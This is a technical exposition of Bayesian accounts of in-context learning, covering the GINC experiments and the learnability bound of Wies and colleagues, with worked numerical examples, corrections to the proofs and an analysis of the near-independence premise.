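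These successes appear to lie outside the theorem's guarantee, so its condition, though sufficient for in-context learning, is evidently far from necessary. With 100 hidden states, s is at most 1/100, so the start term is at least 4.6 nats. The chain is also far more likely to reach the current entity's delimiter state than another entity's. The recipe for the transition matrices makes b/a at least 81, so the delimiter term is at least 8.8 nats. For the guarantee to apply, each demonstration would have to supply more than 13 nats. A rough calculation from the same recipe gives about 0.6 nats per transition between properties and at most about 2.3 for the first token, or roughly 8 nats in a demonstration of length 10. With error terms this large, the bound in Theorem 3 is also vacuous for demonstrations shorter than 21 tokens.

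**Model size.** Xie and colleagues suggest that size helps in-context learning beyond its effect on the fit to the pretraining data, because their 12- and 16-layer models had the same validation loss at vocabulary 50 (1.33) but different accuracies. The evidence is weak, since the 95 per cent intervals for those accuracies (±7.1 and ±3.4 points) overlap. The 4-layer model's lower accuracy is easier to explain, because its loss was higher (1.50). Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found that smaller models were systematically undertrained when all sizes received the same number of training steps. When they equalised computation instead, a 4-layer model reached a loss of 1.333 on their version of GINC, against 1.330 for 12 and 16 layers. Models with one or two layers still showed no in-context learning.

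Arora and colleagues also fitted a formula derived from Bayes' rule to the probability of the correct token as the number of demonstrations increased. When fitted to only the first 5 per cent of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with a normalised error of 0.049, against 0.062 for a power law, the best of three alternatives. All four formulas did about equally well when fitted to all the points, so the shape of a curve is weak evidence for any one of them. The fitted priors were more informative, as they were roughly equal across the five tasks, matching the training data.

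Ablations by Xie and colleagues showed that in-context learning needed the mixture. When they pretrained a 4-layer transformer on a single task, its accuracy did not improve with more demonstrations. Pretraining on random transitions, which exposed the model to every pair of adjacent tokens, also failed to produce in-context learning. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) generalises the point beyond hidden Markov models. If training sequences come from several processes with different long-run statistics, a network that minimises its loss must infer which process generated the sequence, and its predictions improve along the sequence as it does so.

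Accuracy also did not improve when the prompts came from five new random transition matrices. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the true task is in the mixture.

**Order.** Xie and colleagues tested all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four demonstrations. The accuracy of the 4-layer model varied by 10 to 40 per cent between orders of the same set, and researchers have seen similar swings in GPT-3. If the demonstrations were independent, the exact posterior would not depend on their order. In a mixture of hidden Markov models it can, because reordering changes which tokens are adjacent where one demonstration ends and the next begins. The experiment does not separate this effect from the network's errors.

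In a variant with 12 tasks and more predictable transitions, prompts with no demonstrations beat prompts with a few, and accuracy recovered with more demonstrations. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar prompt structure is initially distracting. The delimiter term fits this explanation, because more predictable transitions make some moves to a delimiter very improbable under the true task, which lowers a and raises the error term.

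The theory implies that longer demonstrations help even if they add no input-output pairs. On LAMBADA, a passage-completion task, GPT-3 scored 69.8 per cent with five short examples and 70.7 per cent with five examples about twice as long. Ten different short examples gave 71.4 per cent, while repeating the original five short examples gave 69.6 per cent. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small and reported without error bars.

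### A close fit is not enough

Theorem 1 applies to a language model only if the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) proved in *Position* that a near-perfect fit is not enough. For any ε above zero and any sufficiently long prompt, they construct a model that is within KL divergence ε of the mixture but gives the wrong answer. The model matches the mixture except after a few sequences that end like a prompt, where it swaps the probabilities of the two most likely answers. These sequences are so rare in pretraining that the swap barely affects the loss.

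The proof constructs a different model for each prompt length, with no claim that training would produce one. The GINC results suggest that ordinary training usually does not produce such a model, since the networks learned from demonstrations even though they fitted the mixture only approximately. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this learning to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and its training method to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. A low pretraining loss is therefore not enough to show that a model will use demonstrations as the theorem describes.

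### Hidden Markov models in trained networks

The LSTM's lead on GINC is consistent with the results of Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*. They trained recurrent networks and transformers on individual hidden Markov models, and the recurrent networks learned faster and more accurately on every one. A recurrent network updates a summary of the past at each token, much as the exact calculation updates its probabilities for the hidden state. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence, and for some structured models the depth it needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length.

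A small transformer can nevertheless come very close to exact inference. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports results for a network of 2.68 million parameters trained on sequences of length 20. Up to that length, the entropy of its next-token predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits at length 30 and 0.029 bits at length 50. The entropy could match even if the probabilities of individual tokens did not.

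Large language models have a harder task, since they must predict a hidden Markov model they weren't trained on. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 hidden Markov models with no further training. Each prompt was an unbroken sequence of up to 2,048 observations rather than a set of delimited demonstrations. Accuracy usually approached that of a benchmark given the true parameters. It reliably reached this level when the process had little randomness and the hidden chain mixed quickly, meaning that its state soon depended little on earlier states. When the chain mixed slowly, accuracy reached this level late or not at all. The number of hidden states made no difference when the amount of randomness was held constant.

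The benchmark in that study used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most probable path of hidden states. The best prediction averages over all the states the chain might be in, so the benchmark was slightly suboptimal. A predictor that used only the last few observations also came close to the benchmark when the influence of past states faded quickly. High accuracy in those cases therefore does not show that a language model tracks the hidden state over a long context.

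In a follow-up study, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models, using the exact average as the benchmark. Predictions generally moved towards this optimum as the context grew, but no single known algorithm matched the models' predictions in all settings. The researchers then altered the activations in Qwen3-1.7B that encoded each candidate algorithm's estimate and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The most effective candidate predicts from a short window of recent observations, with weights it learns from the sequence. They concluded that the models approximate the optimum in this way even where a longer memory would give better predictions.

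Given these results, GINC's failure on unseen tasks may reflect its narrow training mixture more than any limit of transformers. A GINC model can do well by choosing among five chains stored in its weights, whereas Qwen and Llama had to estimate an unfamiliar chain from the prompt. This explanation would fit the contrast that Gibson and colleagues found between training on few chains and on many.

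## The bound for a finite number of demonstrations

Xie and colleagues' theorem assumes hidden Markov models, a language model that fits its pretraining text exactly, and the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved that a finite number of demonstrations suffices for mixtures of any kind of task, even if the model fits the mixture only approximately. But the proof requires the tasks to differ a great deal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each demonstration has to favour the true task over every rival by more than 86.6 nats on average, compared with 0.368 nats in the film-review example.

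### A definition of learnability

Wies and colleagues started from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It is used to determine how many random examples a learner needs to reach a low error with high probability. In the in-context version, the model first learns from pretraining examples. Its weights then stay fixed, and everything else it learns about the task comes from the demonstrations.

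A class of tasks is in-context learnable after pretraining on a given distribution if there exist a pretraining algorithm and two functions, one for the number of pretraining examples and one for the number of demonstrations, with the following property. Choose any tolerance γ, any failure probability δ and any task in the class. If both numbers exceed the values of their functions at γ and δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

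$$\text{error of the model's top answer} \;-\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;\le\; \gamma.$$

The probability is over the random draw of both the pretraining examples and the demonstrations. A single model has to work for every task in the class. The definition compares the model's error with the lowest achievable error because some tasks are noisy. If labels match the film reviews nine times in ten, even the best possible predictor gets a tenth of new reviews wrong. As in Xie and colleagues' theorem, only the model's most probable answer counts, so a model that gives the right label a probability of 0.6 does as well as one that gives it 0.9.

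The class is *efficiently* learnable if both functions are polynomial in ln(1/γ), ln(1/δ) and the logarithm of the number of tasks.

Each demonstration consists of T tokens drawn from the true task. The first T − 1 are the input and the last is the label. The demonstrations are independent, and a delimiter follows each. Each demonstration starts as a document from that task would, so the bound has no counterpart to the start term in Xie and colleagues' condition. The joins between demonstrations are still unnatural, because the prompt has a delimiter there whether or not the task would have produced one.

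### The four assumptions

- **Learnable pretraining distribution.** With enough pretraining examples, the model's probability for any next token is within a small error of the mixture's probability, after every possible sequence. The number of examples needed is polynomial in the inverse of that error and in 1/δ.
- **Near-independence.** There is a constant c₁ between 0 and 1 such that, for every task θ and any two strings s and s′ separated by the delimiter d,

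$$c_1 \;\le\; \frac{p(s\,d \mid \theta)\; p(s' \mid \theta)}{p(s\,d\,s' \mid \theta)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{c_1}.$$

- **Token probability floor.** Every task gives every token a probability above c₂ in every context.
- **Prior floor.** Every task in the mixture has a prior of at least c₃.

The near-independence constant lets the proof split the prompt's probability into one factor per demonstration. It applies within each task, so the mixture as a whole can still depend strongly on what came before a delimiter, and the posterior can still change as demonstrations accumulate. The token floor keeps an unnatural join from giving the whole prompt zero probability. The prior floor limits how much less probable the true task can be than the other tasks before any demonstrations. Later work uses similar premises. For example, *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that text is nearly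 Markov and that the tasks have roughly balanced priors.

The assumption about pretraining is stronger than a low pretraining loss, because it requires the model to be accurate after every sequence, however rare. It therefore rules out models like Reizinger and colleagues' counterexample, which can have a low pretraining loss.

### Lemma 1: the likelihood ratio shrinks

Let κ be the smallest KL divergence between the true task θ* and any rival, in nats per demonstration. Lemma 1 requires the separation

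$$\kappa \;>\; 8\ln\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}.$$

Under this condition, the likelihood ratio of any given rival is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of demonstrations n exceeds both

$$\frac{16\,T^2 \ln^2\!\frac{1}{c_2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\kappa^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}{\kappa - 8\ln\frac{1}{c_1c_2}}.$$

The first expression, the fluctuation term, is the number of demonstrations needed to make an unlucky set improbable. The second, the evidence term, is the number needed to reduce the ratio to ε if the set is no unluckier than allowed. The lemma holds even if the labels in the prompt are wrong.

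The proof has six steps, with Sₙ standing for the n demonstrations and their delimiters.

1. **Factorise the prompt.** Near-independence applies at each delimiter between two demonstrations. Under any task, therefore,

$$c_1^{\,n} \;\le\; \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i, y_i, d \mid \theta)}{p(S_n \mid \theta)} \;\le\; c_1^{-n}.$$

This error enters the likelihood ratio twice, once for the rival task and once for the true task. At worst, the two errors together add 2 ln(1/c₁) per demonstration to the rival's log odds.

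2. **Pay for the delimiters.** The probability of a demonstration with its delimiter is p(xᵢ, yᵢ | θ) times the probability of a delimiter at that point, which lies between c₂ and 1. In the worst case it is c₂ under the true task and 1 under the rival, which costs ln(1/c₂) per demonstration.

3. **Pay for wrong labels.** If the prompt contains a wrong label, the proof replaces it with the one the task would have drawn. The label is one token, so the replacement changes the demonstration's probability by a factor between c₂ and 1/c₂ under each task. This costs up to 2 ln(1/c₂). The total is 2 ln(1/c₁) + 3 ln(1/c₂), which Wies and colleagues round up to 4 ln(1/(c₁c₂)). With ỹᵢ for the corrected labels,

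$$\ln\frac{p(S_n\mid\theta)}{p(S_n\mid\theta^*)} \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i + 4n\ln\frac{1}{c_1c_2}, \qquad Z_i = \ln\frac{p(x_i,\tilde y_i\mid\theta)}{p(x_i,\tilde y_i\mid\theta^*)}.$$

4. **Take expectations.** The true task generates the corrected demonstrations, so the average of Zᵢ is minus the KL divergence, and hence at most −κ.

5. **Bound the fluctuations.** Any string of T tokens has a probability between c₂ᵀ and 1, so Zᵢ lies between −T ln(1/c₂) and T ln(1/c₂). Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent variables confined to intervals. If each interval has width w, the sum of n variables exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nw²)). Here w is 2T ln(1/c₂). Setting t to nκ/2 makes the failure probability at most

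$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\kappa^2}{8\,T^2\ln^2\frac{1}{c_2}}\right).$$

6. **Combine.** Outside that event the Zᵢ sum to at most −nκ/2. Adding the penalty from step 3 gives

$$\frac{p(S_n\mid\theta)}{p(S_n\mid\theta^*)} \;<\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{2}\left(\kappa - 8\ln\frac{1}{c_1c_2}\right)\right).$$

The penalty has doubled from 4 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) to 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) because the proof reserves half of κ to allow for an unfavorable sample of demonstrations. If κ is below the threshold, the bound grows with n and is uninformative.

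The failure probability in step 5 falls to δ once n reaches 8T² ln²(1/c₂) ln(1/δ)/κ². Wies and colleagues print 16 instead of 8, which gives a valid bound but twice as many demonstrations as their argument requires. The UC San Diego mathematical statistics lecture notes *MATH 281C* prove the inequality with the sharper constant. The proof applies Markov's inequality to the exponential of λ times the centred sum, shows that each variable contributes at most λ²w²/8 to the exponent, and then chooses the λ that minimizes the bound.

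The bound for independent demonstrations in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* has the same form. Lemma 1 adds a penalty for joining demonstrations, and this penalty determines which tasks the lemma covers.

### Tasks that the lemma covers

The label is a single token, so it contributes at most ln(1/c₂) to the KL divergence, which is at most an eighth of the threshold, and the inputs must supply the rest. Two tasks with the same inputs but different labels, such as the sentiment task and its coin-flip alternative, therefore cannot satisfy the condition, however reliable the labels are.

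This also explains why the lemma holds even when labels are wrong. It applies only where the inputs alone nearly identify the task, so every label in the prompt could be wrong without changing the lemma's conclusion. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it, and they cite experiments in which random labels barely reduced accuracy. The lemma is consistent with those experiments, but it does not independently support their conclusion, because the separation condition already excludes the tasks for which labels matter most. They acknowledge in a footnote that predictions should depend on the labels when tasks differ mainly in their labels.

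GINC does not meet the lemma's condition either. Its vocabulary has 50 tokens, so c₂ is at most 1/50 and the threshold is at least 31 nats. A demonstration of length 10 provided roughly 8 nats, which was already too little for Xie and colleagues' asymptotic theorem, which required more than 13, and is even further below the threshold for the finite bound.

*SkillGen* (2025), which builds prompts for language-model agents from short, reusable pieces of past attempts, restates Lemma 1 to argue that content critical to a decision makes the task easier to identify. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Qwen-Turbo's success rate was 3.7 points higher with the selected segments than with full retrieved demonstrations. The shorter prompt could have helped by providing more evidence per token or by giving the model less irrelevant text to process. The success rate does not measure the likelihood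 ratio, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### From the ratio to correct answers

Theorem 1 turns the bound on the likelihood ratio into a statement about the prediction. Take a test input x and two candidate labels, and let the margin Δ be the difference between their probabilities under the true task. For enough demonstrations, the Bayes-optimal predictor also prefers the better label, with a margin of more than

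$$\frac{\Delta}{2} - (1 - c_1^2),$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. If the two labels have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and c₁ is 0.95, the guaranteed margin is 0.30. If c₁ is 1, it is 0.40.

The proof compares the true task's contribution to the prediction with everyone else's. Write C for p(θ*) p(Sₙ | θ*) p(x | θ*) and D for the sum of the same product over the rivals. Up to the near-independence constant, D/C is the posterior odds against the true task, and

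$$\frac{D}{C} \;\le\; \sum_{\theta\neq\theta^*} \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\cdot\frac{p(S_n\mid\theta)}{p(S_n\mid\theta^*)}\cdot\frac{1}{p(x\mid\theta^*)}.$$

The priors add up to at most 1 and p(θ*) is at least c₃, so the prior ratios sum to at most 1/c₃. The token floor keeps p(x | θ*) above c₂ᵀ. The rivals then take away less than half of the margin if every likelihood ratio is below

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{5}\,\Delta\; c_1^{2}\, c_2^{T}\, c_3 .$$

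The remaining loss, 1 − c₁², arises because even the true task's prediction may depend slightly on the text before the last delimiter, where the prompt joins the test input.

To predict well, then, the evidence term needs ln(1/ε) to be

$$\ln\frac{5}{\Delta} + 2\ln\frac{1}{c_1} + T\ln\frac{1}{c_2} + \ln\frac{1}{c_3}.$$

The third part is by far the largest. It is needed because Theorem 1 covers every possible test input, including any that are much more likely under a rival task than under the true one. Such inputs are rare in practice. Averaged over inputs from the true task, p(x | θ)/p(x | θ*) equals 1, so for a given rival it exceeds 100 on at most 1 per cent of them. Learnability is defined by average error, so a proof could allow a small share of failures and replace T ln(1/c₂) with something like ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

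Theorem 2 replaces the Bayes-optimal predictor with a trained model whose token probabilities may be off by up to η. There are two cases for each test input.

- If the best label leads every alternative by at least 8η, the theorem uses a further premise, that the smallest margin in the task is at least 4(1 − c₁²). The loss at the join is then at most Δ/4, so the Bayes-optimal predictor keeps a margin above Δ/4, which is at least 2η. An error of η in each probability cannot reverse the order of the labels, and the model gives the best answer.
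- If the model chooses some other label, the gap between the two must have been less than 8η. Choosing the wrong label then adds less than 8η to the error on that input.

Setting η to γ/8 gives an excess error of at most γ, as the definition requires. Near-ties between labels are harmless because the definition measures excess error, and confusing two almost equally good labels adds almost none.

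The premise about margins is restrictive unless c₁ is very close to 1. When c₁ is 0.95, the best label must lead every other label by 0.39 on every input. Because a margin cannot exceed 1, no task qualifies when c₁ is below about 0.87. Objections to near-independence therefore apply to this step as well as to the separation condition. The conference version includes a lemma that requires only a margin above 1 − c₁², or about 0.10 when c₁ is 0.95, but it needs more accurate pretraining. Theorem 2 still states the stricter premise.

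### A numerical example

Wies and colleagues give no numerical example, so the figures below are calculated from their published formulas. Let the vocabulary have 50,000 tokens, and let c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1/50,000, T = 20 and δ = 0.05. These values make the theorem's requirements easier to meet. Setting c₁ = 1 assumes full independence, which removes every penalty that involves c₁. The probability floor, c₂, is set to the highest value possible with this vocabulary, at which all tokens would be equally probable under every task and no two tasks would differ. A realistic floor is lower, which makes every requirement below harder to meet.

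ln 50,000 is 10.82, so the separation has to exceed 8 × 10.82, or 86.6 nats. The largest possible KL divergence for a demonstration of 20 tokens is 20 × 10.82, or 216.4 nats. At 100 nats, the fluctuation term is

$$\frac{16 \times 20^2 \times 10.82^2 \times \ln 20}{100^2} \approx 224.5,$$

so the bound asks for 225 demonstrations. The table gives the counts for other separations. The column for identification uses ε = 0.01, and the column for prediction uses a margin of 0.5 and a prior floor of 0.001. The bound requires the larger of the fluctuation term and the relevant evidence term.

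| KL divergence (nats) | Fluctuation term, as printed | Fluctuation term, constant 8 | Evidence term, identification | Evidence term, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 278 | 139 | 3 | 132 |
| 100 | 225 | 113 | 1 | 34 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 8 |
| 216.4 (the maximum) | 48 | 24 | 1 | 4 |

The last row shows a limit that holds for any vocabulary and any length of demonstration. Because κ is at most T ln(1/c₂), the fluctuation term is never below 16 ln(1/δ). At 95 per cent confidence, the printed bound therefore gives no guarantee for fewer than 48 demonstrations, even for tasks that differ as much as the token floor allows. The sharper constant lowers this minimum to 24. GPT-3's prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, so the bound at its most favourable falls within the range people use, but it cannot explain success with five demonstrations.

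Longer demonstrations make the separation easier to reach but do not lower the number of demonstrations required. If each token provides a fixed number of nats of evidence, κ grows in proportion to T, and T cancels from the fluctuation term. A separation of 100 nats over 20 tokens is 5 nats per token, so a typical token is about 150 times as probable under the true task as under the rival. At 1 nat per token, each demonstration would need at least 87 tokens to pass the threshold, and the printed bound would then require about 5,600 demonstrations, or nearly half a million tokens.

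In an exact Bayesian calculation with independent demonstrations that supply 100 nats each, one demonstration is enough on average to overcome a prior of 0.001 and reach a 99 per cent posterior. The bound differs so much mostly because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the width of the interval that contains each Zᵢ. As UC San Diego's notes explain, the inequality in effect replaces the variance with its largest possible value, a quarter of the squared width, and this is very loose when the variable seldom comes near the ends of its interval. For the log-likelihood ratios here, the interval allows a single demonstration to favour the rival by 216 nats, but under the true task the probability of a demonstration that misleading is at most e⁻²¹⁶.

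The film-review example shows why the bound is loose. Its κ of 0.368 fails the separation condition, so the theorem gives no count. Ignoring that condition and using only the fluctuation term, with the same T and c₂, gives about 16.6 million demonstrations, compared with 27 in the exact calculation. Nearly all of this excess comes from the assumed width of 433 nats. The actual log ratio takes two values that are 2.2 nats apart, and Hoeffding's inequality with that width gives 214. A normal approximation, which also uses the variance, lowers the count to 77. The rest of the gap arises because the proof requires the evidence to reach half its expected total. After 77 demonstrations, that half is about 14 nats, but 4.6 would be enough.

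### Errors in the proofs and differences between versions

The paper exists as a preprint and as a conference version, published at NeurIPS in 2023, and a few of the formulas are wrong in one or both. Two of the errors are harmless. In the proof of Lemma 1, both versions print the delimiter inequality the wrong way round, as

$$p(x,y\mid\theta) \le p(x,y,d\mid\theta) \le c_2\, p(x,y\mid\theta).$$

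This cannot be true, since adding a token never makes a string more probable. The correct statement is that p(x, y, d | θ) lies between c₂ p(x, y | θ) and p(x, y | θ), which is consistent with the next line of the proof. In the proof of Theorem 1, both versions have a plus sign in the term for the weaker label where the algebra gives a minus. Dividing the lower bound on the difference between the two labels by the upper bound on p(Sₙ, x | θ) avoids the problem and recovers the stated loss of 1 − c₁² whenever the resulting margin is positive, which is the only case Theorem 2 needs.

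The exponent on the token floor changes the number of demonstrations required. At the end of the proof of Theorem 1, the preprint uses a factor of c₂ in the target ratio, although the preceding lines derive c₂ᵀ. The conference version corrects this. In the example at 100 nats, the evidence term for prediction is 3 with the preprint's formula and 34 with the corrected one. The theorem still holds as stated because both versions already allow the number of demonstrations to grow polynomially with T.

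Neither version deals properly with many rivals. The conference version states Lemma 1 for one rival at a time, but Theorem 1 requires every rival's ratio to be small in the same prompt. The standard remedy is a union bound, which divides the failure probability among the rivals. A prior floor of 0.001 allows up to 999 rivals, which raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 9.9 and the fluctuation term at 100 nats from 225 to 742. The printed formula therefore understates the number of demonstrations required, though that number is still logarithmic in the number of tasks, as the definition of efficient learning allows.

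Theorem 2 also does not establish efficient learning as the conference version defines it. The definition requires the amount of pretraining data and the number of demonstrations to be polynomial in ln(1/γ) and ln(1/δ), but that version's assumption about pretraining provides an amount of data polynomial only in 1/γ and 1/δ, which can be exponentially larger. The number of demonstrations does meet the definition, as long as the rarest task is not far rarer than it would be if all tasks were equally common, because ln(1/c₃) is then comparable to the logarithm of the number of tasks.

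The most consequential discrepancy is in the separation condition and appears in both versions. Lemma 1 requires κ to exceed 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)), whereas Theorem 2 requires it to exceed only ln(1/(c₁c₂)). In the example, these thresholds are 86.6 and 10.8 nats. Theorem 2 relies on Theorem 1, which relies on Lemma 1, so the proof supports only the stricter condition. At a separation of 50 nats, for example, Theorem 2 guarantees learning, but the evidence term in Lemma 1 is negative and gives no number of demonstrations.

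More careful accounting can close part of the gap. If every label in the prompt is correct, step 3 of the proof is unnecessary and the penalty falls to 2 ln(1/c₁) + ln(1/c₂). With c₁ = 1, this equals the threshold in Theorem 2. The proof can also reserve more than half of κ for fluctuations, since the smaller penalty uses less of it. At 100 nats, reserving 89 per cent and using the sharper Hoeffding constant reduces the number of demonstrations needed for identification against one rival from 225 to 36. The weaker condition is therefore provable for correct labels and full independence, and the number of demonstrations depends on how much of κ remains after the penalty. When c₁ is below 1, or when the labels may be wrong, this argument still requires a larger separation than Theorem 2 states.

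## The premise that demonstrations are nearly independent

The near-independence premise of Wies and colleagues keeps the ratio of p(s d | θ) p(s′ | θ) to p(s d s′ | θ) between c₁ and 1/c₁, for every task θ and every pair of strings s and s′ with the delimiter d between them. Written as a condition on the later text, this becomes:

$$c_1\, p(s' \mid \theta) \;\le\; p(s' \mid s\,d, \theta) \;\le\; \frac{p(s' \mid \theta)}{c_1}.$$

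Under any one task, then, text after a line break must have nearly the same probability as it would have at the start of a document, whatever came before it. The condition covers strings of every length, however rare, so a single pair of earlier text and continuation that is far from independent can set the value of c₁ for the whole mixture. The condition also applies to the whole continuation, not to each token separately. If c₁ is 0.9, earlier text can make the next line, or the next thousand lines taken together, at most 11 per cent more probable.

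Within a demonstration, the output can depend on the input as strongly as the task requires, provided that no delimiter separates them.

### Why the mixture can still be dependent

The condition applies only within each task. If it held for the whole mixture with c₁ equal to 1, earlier lines could not change the prediction for later ones, and demonstrations would be useless. In the invented mixture of nationality and occupation tasks, the lines are fully independent given the task, so c₁ is 1. Yet after two lines that end in a nationality, the probability that the next line ends in one rises from 0.26 to 0.86, and the probability that it ends in an occupation falls from 0.74 to 0.14, a factor of 5.4. A constant for the whole mixture could therefore be no higher than about 0.19.

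This change comes entirely from the posterior over tasks, since neither task's own prediction has changed. Wies and colleagues likewise describe the prompt as reweighting the prior over tasks. Under this premise, a prompt can therefore convey almost nothing except the identity of the task.

### How close to 1 the constant must be

Theorem 2, the guarantee for trained models, requires the best label to lead by at least 4(1 − c₁²). Since no margin exceeds 1, c₁ must be at least √3/2, or about 0.866. Even that is slightly too low, because a margin of 1 means that the label is certain, and the token probability floor rules out certainty. Tasks with noisier labels need a higher constant:

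| Probabilities of the two labels | Margin | Smallest c₁ | Most that earlier text can raise the probability of later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.866 | 15.5% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.894 | 11.8% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.935 | 6.9% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.975 | 2.6% |

Much of this strictness comes from how the proof accounts for errors. If the true task already has nearly all the posterior weight, earlier demonstrations can mislead the predictor only by changing the relative probabilities of two labels under that task. Applying the premise to each label shows that the ratio of the better label's probability to the other's is multiplied by c₁² at worst. The better label therefore stays ahead if the original ratio exceeds 1/c₁². For labels with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, any c₁ above 1/3 is enough, whereas the theorem requires 0.894. For 0.6 and 0.4, c₁ must exceed 0.816,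 compared with 0.975 in the theorem. The theorem requires a larger c₁ because its proof subtracts 1 − c₁² from half the margin and reserves a quarter of the margin for the model's own errors.

The constant c₁ also adds 8 ln(1/c₁) to the KL divergence that the separation condition requires. This term is 1.2 nats when c₁ is 0.866 and 8.8 nats when c₁ is 1/3, both small next to the 86.6 nats that the token floor already requires with a vocabulary of 50,000. So unless c₁ is tiny, it matters mainly through its effect on the margin.

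### Texts that break the premise

The constant c₁ is tiny for some ordinary kinds of text, such as song lyrics, log files and legal boilerplate, which repeat lines word for word. Suppose a task repeats the previous line one time in a hundred, and take a line of 20 tokens that each have a log-probability of −3 nats. The line's probability is e⁻⁶⁰ at the start of a document but at least 0.01 right after a first copy, so c₁ can be no higher than about 10⁻²⁴. Longer lines lower this limit further, and because the premise covers strings of every length, no positive c₁ satisfies it for this task.

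Having the same author throughout a document causes a different kind of failure. Suppose the film-review task covers 1,000 equally common authors with unmistakable styles, and each document has one author. A paragraph in author A's style is then 1,000 times as probable after another paragraph by A as at the start of a document, so c₁ is at most 0.001. A paragraph by B would be almost impossible right after one by A, which lowers c₁ further. Word-for-word repetition might affect few line breaks, but shared authorship makes the text after every line break depend on the text before it. On average, the earlier paragraph provides ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, of information about the next, whereas a constant of 0.866 allows at most 0.14 nats.

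In a document with a running argument, later paragraphs use terms and results from earlier ones and often begin with phrases such as "It follows that". If one in fifty later paragraphs begins this way but only one in 10,000 documents does, c₁ is at most 0.005. This problem would remain even if the paragraphs did not depend on each other's content, because the premise compares text after a delimiter with text that opens a document. Titles and greetings cause the reverse problem because they are common at the start of a document and rare afterwards. The premise therefore requires documents to look much the same throughout and their parts to be nearly independent.

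Wies and colleagues concede that the assumption may sound restrictive, but argue that, within a task, "two consecutive paragraphs are not highly dependent". They give no measurements, and their argument concerns typical paragraphs, while the premise covers all strings. How plausible the premise is also depends on the delimiter. They write it as a single line break for clarity, but note that the Evaluation Harness, a standard tool for few-shot tests, can use two, which create a blank line. A blank line usually ends a paragraph, but a single line break may fall between two lines of a poem or a computer program, where the dependence is much stronger.

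Defining tasks more narrowly is one way to preserve the premise. If "film reviews by author A" is a separate task, style no longer makes one paragraph depend on another within a task. The same approach works for "give each country an arbitrary digit and keep to it". Treated as a single task, this violates the premise, because "Germany: 7" is about ten times as probable after an earlier "Germany: 7". If every assignment of digits is a separate task, the lines become independent, but 20 countries require 10²⁰ tasks.

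Narrowing the tasks makes the other premises harder to satisfy. Dividing the film-review task among 1,000 authors divides its prior by 1,000, which adds a tolerable 6.9 nats to ln(1/c₃). But the separation condition must now hold between authors who label reviews identically, and in the example with a vocabulary of 50,000, each demonstration would have to favour the right author by more than 86.6 nats. Narrower tasks also do little for a running argument, where the content of the earlier paragraphs persists rather than an attribute that the document had from the beginning.

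### Whether average dependence would be enough

Few prompts contain the strings that make c₁ so small. A weaker premise might therefore limit dependence only in the prompts that people are likely to write, and for identifying the task this would be enough. Write Oᵢ for demonstration i with its delimiter, and let

$$E_\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p(O_i \mid O_1 \ldots O_{i-1}, \theta)}{p(O_i \mid \theta)}.$$

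This is the average change, in nats per demonstration, that earlier demonstrations make to the log-probability of later ones under task θ. The chain rule of probability then gives an exact identity:

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{p(S_n \mid \theta)}{p(S_n \mid \theta^*)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p(O_i \mid \theta)}{p(O_i \mid \theta^*)} + E_\theta - E_{\theta^*}.$$

If the delimiters are equally probable under both tasks, the sum on the right is the same as for independent demonstrations, and its average is at most −κ. The likelihood ratio therefore shrinks exponentially whenever E_θ − E_θ* stays below κ by a fixed amount in nearly all prompts. Wies and colleagues guarantee this by limiting the dependence for every string under every task, which is a stronger condition than necessary.

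Two of the hard cases then matter much less. Prompts seldom repeat a demonstration word for word, so a task's tendency to copy hardly affects the average. If each demonstration comes from a different author, every join between demonstrations is improbable under the film-review task. But it is about equally improbable under any rival task whose documents also each have a single author, so the two effects cancel in the difference.

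The penalties for jumps between demonstrations do not cancel if they are smaller under the rival task. Suppose each change of author lowers the log-probability by 5 nats under the film-review task but has no effect under a task that produces lists of unrelated sentences. The rival task then gains 5 nats per demonstration, and the content of the demonstrations has to favor the film-review task by more than that. Xie and colleagues make a similar comparison for hidden Markov models with their delimiter term.

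Limiting the average dependence between demonstrations can also be enough for prediction, because learnability is defined in terms of average error. Let ε be the average KL divergence between the true task's label distributions with and without conditioning on the earlier demonstrations. By Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to bound differences in probability, choosing the top label from the distribution altered by those demonstrations adds at most √(2ε) to the error rate. If ε is 0.005 nats, the extra error is at most 10 percentage points.

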